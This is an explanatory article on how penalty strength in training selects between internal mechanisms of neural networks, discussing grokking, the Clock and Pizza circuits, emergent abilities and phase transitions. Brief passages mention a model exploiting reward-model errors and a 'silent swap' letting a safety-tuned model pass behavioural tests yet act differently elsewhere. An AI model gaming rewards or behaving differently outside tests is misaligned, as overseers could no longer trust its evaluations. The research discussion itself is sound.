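# How regularization strength selects between different internal mechanisms during training

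## Penalties, strengths and the mechanisms inside a network

In machine learning, regularization is any term or procedure added to training that favours some solutions over others for reasons besides fitting the data. Engineers have mostly used it against overfitting, in which a model reproduces its training examples closely but does badly on new ones. Its effect on a network's internal mechanisms is less familiar. A large neural network can often perform a task by more than one mechanism, and a regularizer penalizes some of them more than others. Changing its strength can therefore change how a network arrives at its answers, sometimes without changing the answers.

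### The penalized objective

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which form a list θ. Training usually begins with random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on the training examples, and gradient descent lowers that loss step by step. At each step, it computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The learning rate η sets the size of the move.

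Adding a penalty changes the quantity that gradient descent lowers. The new objective is

L_λ(θ) = L_data(θ) + λ · C(θ)

where L_data is the loss on the data, C is some cost that depends on the network, and λ is the penalty strength. With λ at zero only the data count. With λ very large, the cheapest network has the lowest objective however badly it fits, and if the cost is the size of the weights, that network has every weight at zero.

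If two settings of the weights fit the data equally well, L_data is the same for both, and their objectives differ by λ times the difference in their penalties. Any positive λ then gives the setting with the smaller penalty the lower objective. The size of λ affects the ranking only when that setting fits the data worse, because it then has the lower objective only if λ times the reduction in penalty exceeds the increase in L_data.

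### What a penalty can measure

The commonest cost is the sum of the squared weights, ‖θ‖², which gives the L2 penalty. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, use it in the form C(θ) = ½‖θ‖² to study grokking, which is generalization that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data perfectly. The gradient of this cost is θ itself, so a step of gradient descent becomes

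θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L_data(θ)

and every weight shrinks by the fraction ηλ at each step. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a weight that the data did nothing to sustain would halve in about 690 steps. This shrinkage is weight decay.

Weight decay and the L2 penalty have the same effect only under plain gradient descent. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) explains that they differ under Adam, a widely used optimizer that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. When the penalty is part of the loss, Adam rescales its gradient too, so weights with large gradients shrink less than they would under true weight decay. The variant AdamW applies the decay separately. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, point out that some authors omit the factor ½ from the penalty, which doubles the shrinkage, so the same printed λ can stand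 for different strengths in different papers.

The default weight decay in language-model pretraining is 0.1. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that smaller values hardly change the pretraining loss, values between 0.1 and 3 can raise or lower it depending on the setting, and a value of 10 can raise it substantially. The nearly constant loss below 0.1 is weak evidence that the network's internal mechanisms stay the same there, since two different mechanisms can have the same loss.

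A penalty can also use other measures of the weights. The ℓ1 penalty adds up their absolute values, and the nuclear norm adds up the singular values of each weight matrix, which favours low-rank matrices. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) tried both on modular addition, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Each produced the same delayed generalization as L2, with longer delays at smaller strengths. Under the ℓ1 penalty, the L2 norm rose while the network generalized, so delayed generalization does not require the L2 norm to fall. A trainer can also impose a hard limit instead of a penalty. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training step, until about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. It also limited activations, the intermediate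 values that a network computes from an input, to one nonzero value in four.

Penalties on attention change how information flows between words. Most language models are transformers, which contain attention heads, components that set how much the processing of each word draws on the other words in the text. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a language model that learns by filling in masked words, with an extra loss term equal to λ times the sum of the attention weights between grammatically linked words. A positive λ suppresses this known mechanism, and a negative λ promotes it.

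Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, penalized the number of open attention links, weighting every link equally. They fixed the loss they would accept and let an algorithm adjust the balance between loss and penalty during training. OLMo, a model with 7 billion weights, kept 0.44% of its links while its target loss rose from 2.25 to 2.29. Removing so many links with so little increase in loss suggests that the original model had a lot of freedom in how it could do its work.

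A penalty may also limit information directly. The information bottleneck method compresses an input while keeping information about a target, and a number β sets the trade-off between the two. Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, treat a gradual increase in L2 strength as analogous to this method, because both move from a detailed model to a trivial one. In their account, the L2 approach takes much less computation.

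The remaining family measures distance from a reference. Ersoy and colleagues use a version for weights, λ‖θ − θ_ref‖², which pulls a network towards any chosen point θ_ref. In the fine-tuning of language models, the further training that turns a general text predictor into an assistant, the usual choice is a KL penalty, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. Training then maximizes

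average reward − β_KL · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model under training, π_ref is the reference and the reward scores each answer. The reward often comes from a second network that predicts human ratings, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard reason for the penalty: without it, the model may exploit that network's errors.

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) gives the ideal solution, in which an answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β_KL). One extra unit of reward multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by about 2.7 when β_KL is 1 and about 22,000 when it is 0.1. Many developers now set β_KL to zero for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The KL penalty has attracted most interest on tasks where the score is easier to game.

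KL depends only on outputs, so two models that assign the same probabilities to the same answers have the same KL penalty, even if their internal computations differ. Distance between weights does reflect internal changes, but it also increases when the weights rearrange without changing the computation.

Training is still regularized when every penalty is set to zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists step size, stopping time, initialization and sampling noise as factors that bias which solution training reaches, and calls their effect implicit regularization. A baseline trained at λ = 0 is therefore also biased toward some solutions, and which ones is unknown.

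### Behaviour and mechanism

Two pupils answer every sum on a worksheet correctly, one by recalling a memorized table of the answers and the other by calculating. A teacher cannot tell them apart using sums from the worksheet, but a single new sum may be enough. Their behaviour (the answers they give) is the same on the familiar sums, but their mechanism (the internal computation that turns a question into an answer) differs. A penalty on storage would also affect them differently, because the table grows with every sum added to the worksheet and the method of calculation does not.

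A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one mechanism. A network can contain one circuit for the table and another for the calculation, both contributing to each output, so the comparison with pupils is imperfect.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and nested them properly, or did neither, so a network could classify them correctly by counting or by checking the nesting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on such strings. The researchers then tested the networks on strings such as ")(", which have equal counts but no proper nesting. One group of networks answered as if counting, another as if checking the nesting, and a small third group used only the first symbol.

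Regularization helped decide which rule a network followed. Only one-layer networks trained without weight decay followed the first-symbol rule, and every one-layer network trained with weight decay followed the counting rule. Weight decay pushed networks with one or three layers towards counting, but networks with two layers towards nesting. This is a reason not to assume that a penalty picks out "the simple solution", since which rule incurs the smallest penalty depends on the network implementing it.

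The first-symbol group is also odd because its rule fails on half of the negative training examples, so these networks cannot have been using it on familiar strings. Li and colleagues hypothesize that the rule belongs to a circuit left over from early in training, which later training suppressed only on familiar inputs. Other one-layer networks passed through a similar phase before learning to count, which supports this hypothesis.

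Developers fine-tune models to refuse dangerous requests or answer honestly, and they check the result mostly by how the models behave on test prompts. If a penalty can replace the mechanism behind such behaviour without changing any tested answer (a silent swap), a model could pass its tests and still act differently in untested situations.

### Strength, time and data

Experimenters vary three things in this field, and it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of another.

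The experimenter trains a network to the end at one penalty strength λ, repeats the training at another, and compares the finished networks. Ersoy and colleagues start each run from the previous run's final weights, which is faster but leaves open whether the result depends on whether λ is raised or lowered between runs.

A network's mechanisms can change during a single run while λ stays fixed. In ordinary BERT training, with no penalty on grammar, Chen and colleagues saw attention to grammatical neighbours appear almost entirely within one brief window, during a steep fall in loss between 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Such a sudden change during training is not evidence that a small change in λ would have a sudden effect. Experimenters can also change λ during a run, as Chen and colleagues did when they held it at 0.001 for the first 3,000 steps and then set it to zero.

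The amount or kind of training data can change the mechanism even without a penalty. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on sequences drawn from a fixed number of tasks. In one version, each task is an urn with its own mix of coloured balls, and the network predicts the next draw. It can memorize, by inferring which training urn the balls came from, or generalize, by estimating the mix from the balls drawn so far. With the length of training fixed, increasing the number of urns shifted the networks from memorizing to generalizing. With an intermediate number of urns, longer training shifted them back to memorizing. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports a related crossover between idealized predictors, in which a memorizing predictor's loss rises above a generalizing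 predictor's as the data becomes more diverse.

The effects of regularization strength and training time are the hardest to separate. Each step of weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength, so a tenth of the strength needs about ten times as many steps for the same shrinkage. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on modular addition over an 84 by 90 grid of learning rates and weight decay strengths, stopping each after 24,000 updates. When ηλ was small, the networks memorized the training sums but did not generalize. According to the theory they fit to the grid, most of those networks had not trained long enough to generalize, so their final scores would not show that weak decay selects memorization.

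### Three possible effects of a stronger penalty

The central question is how changing only λ affects the mechanism. A stronger penalty might switch the mechanism, so that beyond some value of λ a different one mainly produces the output. It might strengthen one circuit and weaken another while both remain. Or it might change only how quickly the network learns the same final mechanism.

Ersoy and colleagues clearly demonstrated that a network can change abruptly as the regularization strength λ increases. They trained networks to recognize handwritten digits and raised λ in small increments. The error jumped at five main points, and at each jump the network lost the ability to recognize particular digits. Networks from three different starting points gave curves that coincided. The experiment shows abilities being lost, however, not one mechanism taking over a task from another.

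Whether a penalty removes a mechanism or merely shrinks it can depend on the penalty's form. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, study shortcuts, features that predict the right answer under some training conditions and fail elsewhere. In their simplest model the network's reliance on a feature is a product of two weights, and they solve for it exactly. If the penalty falls on one of the weights, the reliance at the end of training is

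[a − √(λ₀(λ₀ + λγ))] / m, or zero once the bracket turns negative

and if it falls on the product, the reliance is (a − λ₀) / (m + λγ). Here a (taken as positive and larger than λ₀) measures how well the feature predicts the answer, γ how much it varies between environments, m the curvature of the loss, and λ₀ a fixed background weight decay. Take a = 1, m = 1, γ = 1 and λ₀ = 0.25. Reliance starts at 0.75 in both cases. At λ = 3.75 the penalty on the single weight has eliminated it, and the penalty on the product has left about 0.16, which no finite λ will bring to zero. Even the elimination is gradual, since reliance falls smoothly until it reaches zero, so a mechanism can disappear at a definite strength without any jump.

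Wurgaft and colleagues provide good evidence that a network can mix strategies. They predicted their transformers' outputs almost perfectly by treating them as a weighted average of the memorizing and the generalizing strategy. But they shifted the weighting by changing the data and the length of training, so their result doesn't show how λ affects it.

Most of the evidence that regularization strength affects only how quickly a network generalizes comes from modular arithmetic. Across 293 runs, most of them on such tasks, Truong and colleagues found that the delay before generalization was inversely proportional to weight decay, and Pracher and colleagues found the same for the product ηλ. Varma and colleagues tested the end state directly by taking networks that had generalized and continuing to train them on a smaller set of examples. Test accuracy collapsed below a certain set size, and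 the curves for different strengths of weight decay overlapped almost perfectly, so the outcome depended on the amount of data rather than on λ. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) gives the claim only partial support. In its solvable model, weight decay does not determine whether grokking occurs, but it affects the attainable accuracy as well as the delay.

These answers can be compatible, even for one network and one task. In Pracher and colleagues' grid, λ determines how quickly the network generalizes, but only within a limited range. Above that range, decay keeps the features the task requires from growing large enough for the network to generalize, however long it trains. Even stronger decay prevents the network from fitting the training sums at all.

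## What counts as a different mechanism and as an abrupt change

Whether a stronger penalty replaces a mechanism or only adjusts it depends partly on how finely one distinguishes mechanisms. Counting every difference in weights as a new mechanism would give a different one at each value of λ, while comparing only test answers would miss any change in mechanism that leaves those answers the same.

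### Function, algorithm and implementation

Two networks compute the same function if they give the same output for every possible input. Networks can agree on a test set without computing the same function, as some of Li and colleagues' parenthesis networks did.

An algorithm is the sequence of steps that leads from input to output. One pupil might calculate 15 × 12 by adding 15 twelve times, and another by adding 150 and 30. These are different algorithms, but they give the same answer to every multiplication problem.

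The implementation is the set of weights that carries out the steps. If two neurons are swapped along with all their connections, the list of weights changes but the calculation does not. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, relate such distinctions to the levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in the 1970s. They attribute much of the disagreement about whether separately trained networks learn the same thing to confusion between levels.

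A weight penalty acts directly on the implementation. For example, a ReLU neuron passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so an incoming weight of 4 and an outgoing weight of 1 have the same effect as two weights of 2. The sum of squared weights is 17 for the first pair and 8 for the second, so weight decay favours the second, even though both pairs produce the same output by the same steps. A change in the weights as λ varies is therefore not, on its own, evidence of a new algorithm.

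A model can switch mechanisms without changing its outputs on the training and test inputs. Some untested input will reveal the switch if the new mechanism computes a different function, but none will if it computes the same function by a different algorithm.

### The Clock and the Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two types of network that give the same answers but appear to use different algorithms. Both are small transformers trained on addition modulo 59, a task with only 3,481 possible questions, and both answered with perfect accuracy.

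Both algorithms start by placing each number on a circle. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59 and the whole number k sets the spacing. A clock face works the same way with 12 numbers, 30° apart.

The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. On a 12-hour face, 10 lies at 300° and 3 at 90°, which together make 390°, or 30° after a full turn, so the answer is 1. The network has only the coordinates of the two points, so it needs identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. Attention can supply that multiplication. Each candidate answer c then gets the score

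cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the correct sum. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found this trigonometric algorithm in networks after grokking.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

and all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which "slice" the midpoint is in. For 10 and 3 on the 12-hour face, the midpoint lies at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. Doubling the angle gives 30°, and again the answer is 1. The doubling requires no multiplication of the inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values. The resulting score is

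|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the Pizza unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On the 12-hour face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs get weak scores. The trained networks use several circles with different spacings, so numbers far apart on one circle may be close on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

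They used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly an answer's score responds to a small change in each number's position. The responses match if the network only averages the positions, but generally differ if it multiplies them. Symmetricity was 99.37% for a network with constant attention, which cannot multiply in this way, and 33.36% for one with ordinary attention. Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's score depends on the difference a − b, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the other, consistent with the two formulas.

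A good fit to a formula does not prove that a network uses the corresponding mechanism. For single circles of the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in scores, but the Clock formula explained about 75%, so a researcher who knew only the Clock formula might have accepted it.

Zhong and colleagues then blended learned attention with constant attention, varying the proportion of learned attention from 0 to 1. Networks with little learned attention tended towards the Pizza and those with more towards the Clock, though wider networks needed more learned attention to reach the Clock. They attribute this to wider networks having more capable linear layers, which favour the Pizza, while attention gains less from the extra width.

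They call these transitions sharp, but they also describe a "continuous phase change" and suggest that some networks may combine the two algorithms. To locate the boundary, they sorted runs by cut-offs on the two measures and fitted a line between the groups, which gives a line whether the change is abrupt or gradual. They also excluded networks whose numbers did not form circles, about two thirds of the accurate one-layer networks. They held weight decay at 2 throughout, so the experiment shows that architecture can influence which algorithm a network learns but does not test the effect of λ.

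### One algorithm or two

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to an evenly spaced set, and only 10 is in both sets.

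A prime number such as 59 cannot be divided up like this, so the networks use a looser version. Neurons that share a circle respond most to answers near the correct one on that circle. Each circle arranges the numbers in a different order, so different wrong answers score high on each, and only the correct answer scores high on all of them. McCracken and colleagues prove, for idealized neurons, that the number of circles needed for a clear winner grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They compare the networks' method to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of links, which remains one algorithm whether a programmer stores the waiting items in a linked list or a queue.

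In that account the Clock and the Pizza can still be different circuits, but Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock circuit does not occur naturally. In a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, they found that the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention formed the same flat disc. They also trained 703 networks with each of the two attention designs and found that neurons responded in very similar patterns in both.

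The evidence for a shared geometry is strong, partly because it includes the original networks, but the evidence that no difference remains is weaker. Statistical tests still distinguished the two groups, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues themselves call the difference in gradient symmetricity "very strong". However, neither of the older measures separated every pair of networks, and their ordinary-attention networks covered a wide range of values, which suggests a difference of degree. They also used a far weaker weight penalty than Zhong and colleagues (0.000025 or less, against 2). The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the optimizers apply the penalty differently, but the gap is large enough that λ could still matter.

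According to the later paper, McCracken and colleagues tested 12 strengths of weight decay (λ), and simple waves remained the best description of the first-layer neurons throughout. Varying λ over that range therefore seems not to have changed the abstract algorithm. It is still an open question whether λ changes the mechanism at the finer level of Clock and Pizza.

The finer distinction has practical consequences. When Zhong and colleagues cut networks down to a single circle, the Pizza network failed completely for particular differences between the two numbers, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. A sensible rule is to count two mechanisms as different if they give different results for some input or some intervention, and to state which input or intervention that is. Different results on some inputs matter most for an assistant that might behave differently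 in untested situations, but a difference under intervention, like the one between the Clock and the Pizza, may matter more for a network that someone intends to prune.

### Three kinds of abrupt change

The best solution can jump as the regularization strength λ changes. The best solution, θ*(λ), is the set of weights that minimizes the penalized objective at strength λ. An order parameter is a single measured quantity, such as distance irrelevance, that shows which mechanism the weights use. The best solution jumps at a critical strength if the order parameter approaches one value as λ rises towards that strength and a different value as λ falls towards it. This definition applies to the best solution, which training may not find.

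A network can also change quickly during training while λ stays fixed. The standard example, which Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is the formation of induction heads. These are attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. In the models that Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied, they formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training, and the models got much better at using earlier text in the same period. Mechanisms can also replace each other slowly. Early in the training of a network with ordinary attention, Zhong and colleagues saw a Pizza-like pattern that gradually disappeared.

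In modular arithmetic, the delay before generalization is roughly inversely proportional to λ. Stopping every run at the same step can therefore make a quick change during training look like an abrupt change as λ varies. If the runs stop after 24,000 steps, a network with a delay of 23,000 steps will have generalized and one with a delay of 25,000 will not have, although their values of λ differ by only about 9%.

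Finally, a reported score can jump even when nothing in the network changes abruptly. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the simplest case, in which a test counts as passed only above some threshold, so a steadily improving underlying score is reported as a jump from 0 to 1.

### False jumps from scoring

The best-known dispute about false jumps concerns language model size, not λ. Researchers had reported "emergent abilities", which seemed absent in small models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of score produced most of these jumps.

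If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability of about p^L, assuming independent errors. For a ten-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises the whole-answer score from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. The score stays almost flat and then climbs, even though per-token accuracy rises by the same amount each time.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on the arithmetic of GPT-3 models. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer, the apparent jumps disappeared. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In a large public collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, both of which mark an answer as either right or wrong.

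The objection is correct about many reported jumps, but later work found some that it does not explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used a continuous score, the probability that models gave to the correct option in multiple-choice exams. Performance still began to improve only once the models' general prediction loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps and leave others. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the objection and uses continuous measures from inside the network, but still reports discontinuities during training.

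Studies of mechanisms, like studies of ability, can make a gradual change look abrupt. Labelling a network "Clock" because its distance irrelevance is above a cut-off turns a continuous measure into a yes-or-no answer. If the measure moves steadily from 0.3 to 0.8 as some setting changes, the label still flips at a single point.

### Two outcomes behind one average

Conversely, averages can hide jumps that did occur. Every training run depends on a seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many networks that differed only in their seeds and found that the results often fell into two separate clusters.

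Their clearest example involves a grammatical rule. To turn "The dog that can bark will sleep" into a question, an English speaker moves the main auxiliary verb to the front: "Will the dog that can bark sleep?" A network could instead learn to move the first auxiliary in the sentence, which produces nonsense here but works for simpler sentences. The training questions fitted both rules, but the test questions fitted only the correct one, so a network that followed the correct rule scored 100% and one that followed the other scored 0%.

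With six layers, most of the 80 networks, each trained from a different seed, scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The three-layer networks clustered around 70%, so they applied neither rule consistently. An average of 70% could therefore come from networks that all apply the rules inconsistently, or from a set in which 70% follow one rule perfectly and 30% follow the other.

The same reasoning applies to λ. If a share P(λ) of seeds ends with mechanism B and the rest with A, the average of any measure m is

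(1 − P(λ)) · m_A + P(λ) · m_B

When P rises gradually from 0.1 to 0.9, the average across networks also changes gradually, even though no single network has an intermediate value. Someone who trains only one network at each λ would see either one sudden jump, at a λ that depends on chance, or several jumps back and forth.

Zhao and colleagues observed this pattern when they varied network size. They trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each size. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. But the clusters appeared suddenly once the networks had three layers or two attention heads per layer, which suggests that networks need a minimum size to learn the method at all. The clusters remained when the researchers used continuous scores. They also appeared when the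 researchers partly reset and retrained Qwen2.5, a language model with half a billion weights, from 80 seeds.

This is good evidence that identical settings can lead to different mechanisms, although Zhao and colleagues varied size and training data, not λ. It does not show how common such splits are. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison of language-model training runs in which abilities generally emerged at similar stages regardless of seed, though a few runs differed substantially. A split also does not show which mechanism is the best solution. At a given λ, one of the two usually has the lower objective, and the runs that end with the other have failed to reach it.

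### A network that is 60% one circuit and 40% another

Suppose two circuits, A and B, add their scores, and on a typical question the right answer leads its nearest rival by 10 points, 6 from A and 4 from B. If a stronger penalty changes the split to 4 and 6, B becomes the main source of the output, so the network has switched mechanisms. But the switch is not abrupt, and these answers stay the same. The label "switch" depends only on B's share crossing 50%, so reporting the share is more informative than reporting the label.

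The share also depends on what one measures. With only two candidate answers and the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, a lead of 10 points gives the right answer a probability of 99.995%. Disabling A reduces the lead to 4 points and the probability to 98.2%, while disabling B reduces them to 6 points and 99.75%. A therefore contributes one and a half times as much as B in points, but disabling it lowers the probability about seven times as much. Disabling either circuit alone doesn't change accuracy. An average share of 60% can also arise in different ways, since A might contribute 60% on every question, or everything on 60% of questions and nothing on the rest.

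On an unfamiliar question, the circuits may support different answers. If A gives its answer 6 points and B gives another answer 4, the network gives A's answer a probability of 88%. As the split shifts gradually to 4 and 6, that probability falls gradually to 12%, but the top-ranked answer flips at the midpoint. A system that always outputs its top-ranked answer would suddenly change its answers to such questions, while its test results stayed the same. In a real network, the split would probably vary between questions, which would spread the flips over a range of λ.

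Zhong and colleagues found a more uneven mixture in their constant-attention network, with three main circles and three auxiliary ones that helped with nearly opposite numbers. The main circles alone achieved 99.7% accuracy, and the auxiliary ones alone only 16.7%. The researchers conjecture that the auxiliary circles were more useful early in training, before weight decay pruned the network. The auxiliary circles remained visible in the weights, so finding a circuit does not show that the network still relies on it.

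### Tests for a switch

Ablation means disabling part of a network and observing what changes. In the 60–40 example, disabling either circuit leaves every familiar answer intact, so a researcher who checked only accuracy might conclude that the network needed neither. Measuring the scores, or disabling both circuits together, would correct the mistake. Barez and colleagues add that ablation in a finished model shows only what the model needs at that point in training, not that the circuit's formation caused the ability to appear.

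Unseen inputs can distinguish mechanisms that compute different functions, as the grammar questions did, but not the Clock from the Pizza, because both answer all 3,481 questions correctly. An unusual input may also activate a circuit that has little influence on ordinary inputs, as Li and colleagues suspected of their first-symbol networks, so an odd answer is uncertain evidence of how a network handles ordinary inputs.

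Researchers can use internal measures to detect a difference even when all answers agree, but they must know what to look for. The two measures for the Clock and the Pizza assume that numbers form circles, which is often not the case. A measure designed around the old mechanism might show its decline without identifying the replacement. Barez and colleagues also point out that nearly all evidence linking internal changes to later behaviour is retrospective, because researchers work out a mechanism in the finished network and then look for it in saved copies from earlier in training.

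Intervening while a mechanism forms gives stronger causal evidence. Olsson and colleagues altered the attention calculation so that an induction circuit, which normally needs two layers, could form in one. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text in a way they otherwise never did, and deeper models learned to do so sooner. Chen and colleagues' penalty on grammatical attention is another such intervention. To show that λ causes an abrupt switch, an experimenter would need to train many seeds to completion on both sides of the suspected critical strength, plot the full distribution of a continuous internal measure, and ablate each candidate circuit in both groups.

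## How a gradually changed penalty can produce a sudden choice

A smooth change in the penalty strength λ can abruptly change which mechanism is best. Simple arithmetic shows why, and it applies to any choice between options that differ in error and penalty, so the explanation can begin without details about neural networks.

### A menu of mechanisms

Suppose a network can perform a task in only three ways. Mechanism A is crude but cheap, with an error of 0.30 and a cost of 1. B has an error of 0.10 and a cost of 3, and C has an error of 0.02 and a cost of 11. The error is the loss on the data, the cost is whatever the penalty measures, and the best mechanism has the lowest total,

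error + λ · cost

A and B tie when 0.30 + λ = 0.10 + 3λ, which gives λ = 0.10. In general, two mechanisms tie at

λ* = (difference in error) / (difference in cost)

so B and C tie at 0.08/8 = 0.01. C is therefore best below 0.01, B between 0.01 and 0.10, and A above 0.10. Raising λ from 0.02 to 0.09 leaves the best mechanism unchanged, but raising it from 0.099 to 0.101 replaces B with A and triples the error.

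A fourth mechanism, D, has an error of 0.20 and a cost of 2.5. No value of λ makes D the best, even though it is more accurate than A and has a lower cost than B.

| Mechanism | Error | Cost | Total at λ = 0.005 | Total at λ = 0.05 | Total at λ = 0.10 | Total at λ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1 | 0.305 | 0.350 | 0.400 | 0.450 |
| B | 0.10 | 3 | 0.115 | 0.250 | 0.400 | 0.550 |
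| C | 0.02 | 11 | 0.075 | 0.570 | 1.120 | 1.670 |
| D | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.213 | 0.325 | 0.450 | 0.575 |

D has a lower total than A only when λ is below about 0.067, and a lower total than B only when λ is above 0.20, so D is never the best choice. On a graph of error against cost, D lies above the straight line from A to B, which passes through an error of 0.15 at D's cost of 2.5. If D's error were 0.14, it would lie below the line and be the best choice for λ between 0.08 and about 0.107.

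Optimization researchers call an option like D unsupported. *ParetoChat* (2026) explains that optimizing a weighted sum of objectives finds only the supported options. A hard limit on the penalized quantity can find the others. Here, any limit from 2.5 to just under 3 rules out B and C and leaves D as the most accurate option. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) uses this point to argue for limits over penalties when a requirement is not negotiable. Training under a fixed sparsity limit can therefore favour a mechanism that no strength of a sparsity penalty would, so results from the two kinds of experiment are not interchangeable.

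When the mechanism switches, the error and the cost each jump, but the best total does not. At λ = 0.10, for example, A and B both have a total of 0.40. A graph of the best total against λ is made of straight segments whose slopes are the costs of the mechanisms (11, then 3, then 1), and a switch appears only as a bend. An experimenter who plots only the final penalized loss could easily miss the switch.

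Near a tie, training may also end with either A or B, because the choice makes little difference to the objective. At λ = 0.099, B's total is only 0.002 lower than A's.

As λ rises, the best mechanism's penalty, measured before multiplying by λ, can fall or stay the same but never rise. If a mechanism with a larger penalty were better at the higher λ, its lower error would outweigh its extra penalty there. It would then also be better at the lower λ, where the extra penalty counts for less. If a larger-penalty mechanism reappears in a series of runs at increasing λ, some of those runs must have missed the best solution.

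### Mechanisms with equal error

If two mechanisms have the same error, the formula for the tie gives λ* = 0. Any positive λ then favours the one with the smaller penalty, so the size of λ doesn't affect which mechanism is selected at convergence. It can affect how quickly training moves from one to the other, because a larger λ gives the favoured mechanism a larger advantage. At λ = 0 the two tie, and the choice depends on implicit regularization.

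This restricts how a silent swap could happen. Two mechanisms that give identical outputs on the training data have the same loss, so changing λ from one positive value to another gives no reason to replace one with the other. But the loss also depends on how confident the answers are, so it can differ even when every top-ranked answer stays the same. A swap that looks silent to someone who checks only the top-ranked answers could therefore still depend on λ.

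### From a menu to a continuous range

A real network can vary its weights continuously, so its possible combinations of error and cost have no gaps between them. Each cost has a lowest achievable error, and the efficient combinations form a curve called the Pareto front, along which lower error always means higher cost. In *Multiobjective Optimization and Phase Transitions*, Seoane and Solé (2015) derive the kind of transition from the shape of this front.

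When the front curves towards the origin, the best solution moves along it continuously as λ changes. For example, suppose an unweighted penalty of s gives an error of (1 − s)². The total (1 − s)² + λs is lowest at s = 1 − λ/2, so as λ rises, s falls steadily until it reaches zero at λ = 2 and then stays there. The solution's path has a kink at λ = 2 but no jump, and physicists call such a change a second-order transition.

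A front with a dent produces a jump, or first-order transition, because the best solution skips everything inside the dent. Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which the error is cos x and the cost is sin x, for x between 0° and 90°. When λ is below 1, the best choice is x = 90°, with no error and a cost of 1. When λ is above 1, the best choice is x = 0°, with no cost and an error of 1. The values of x between these two form a continuous range, but none is best at any λ, so the best solution can jump even when the weights are continuous.

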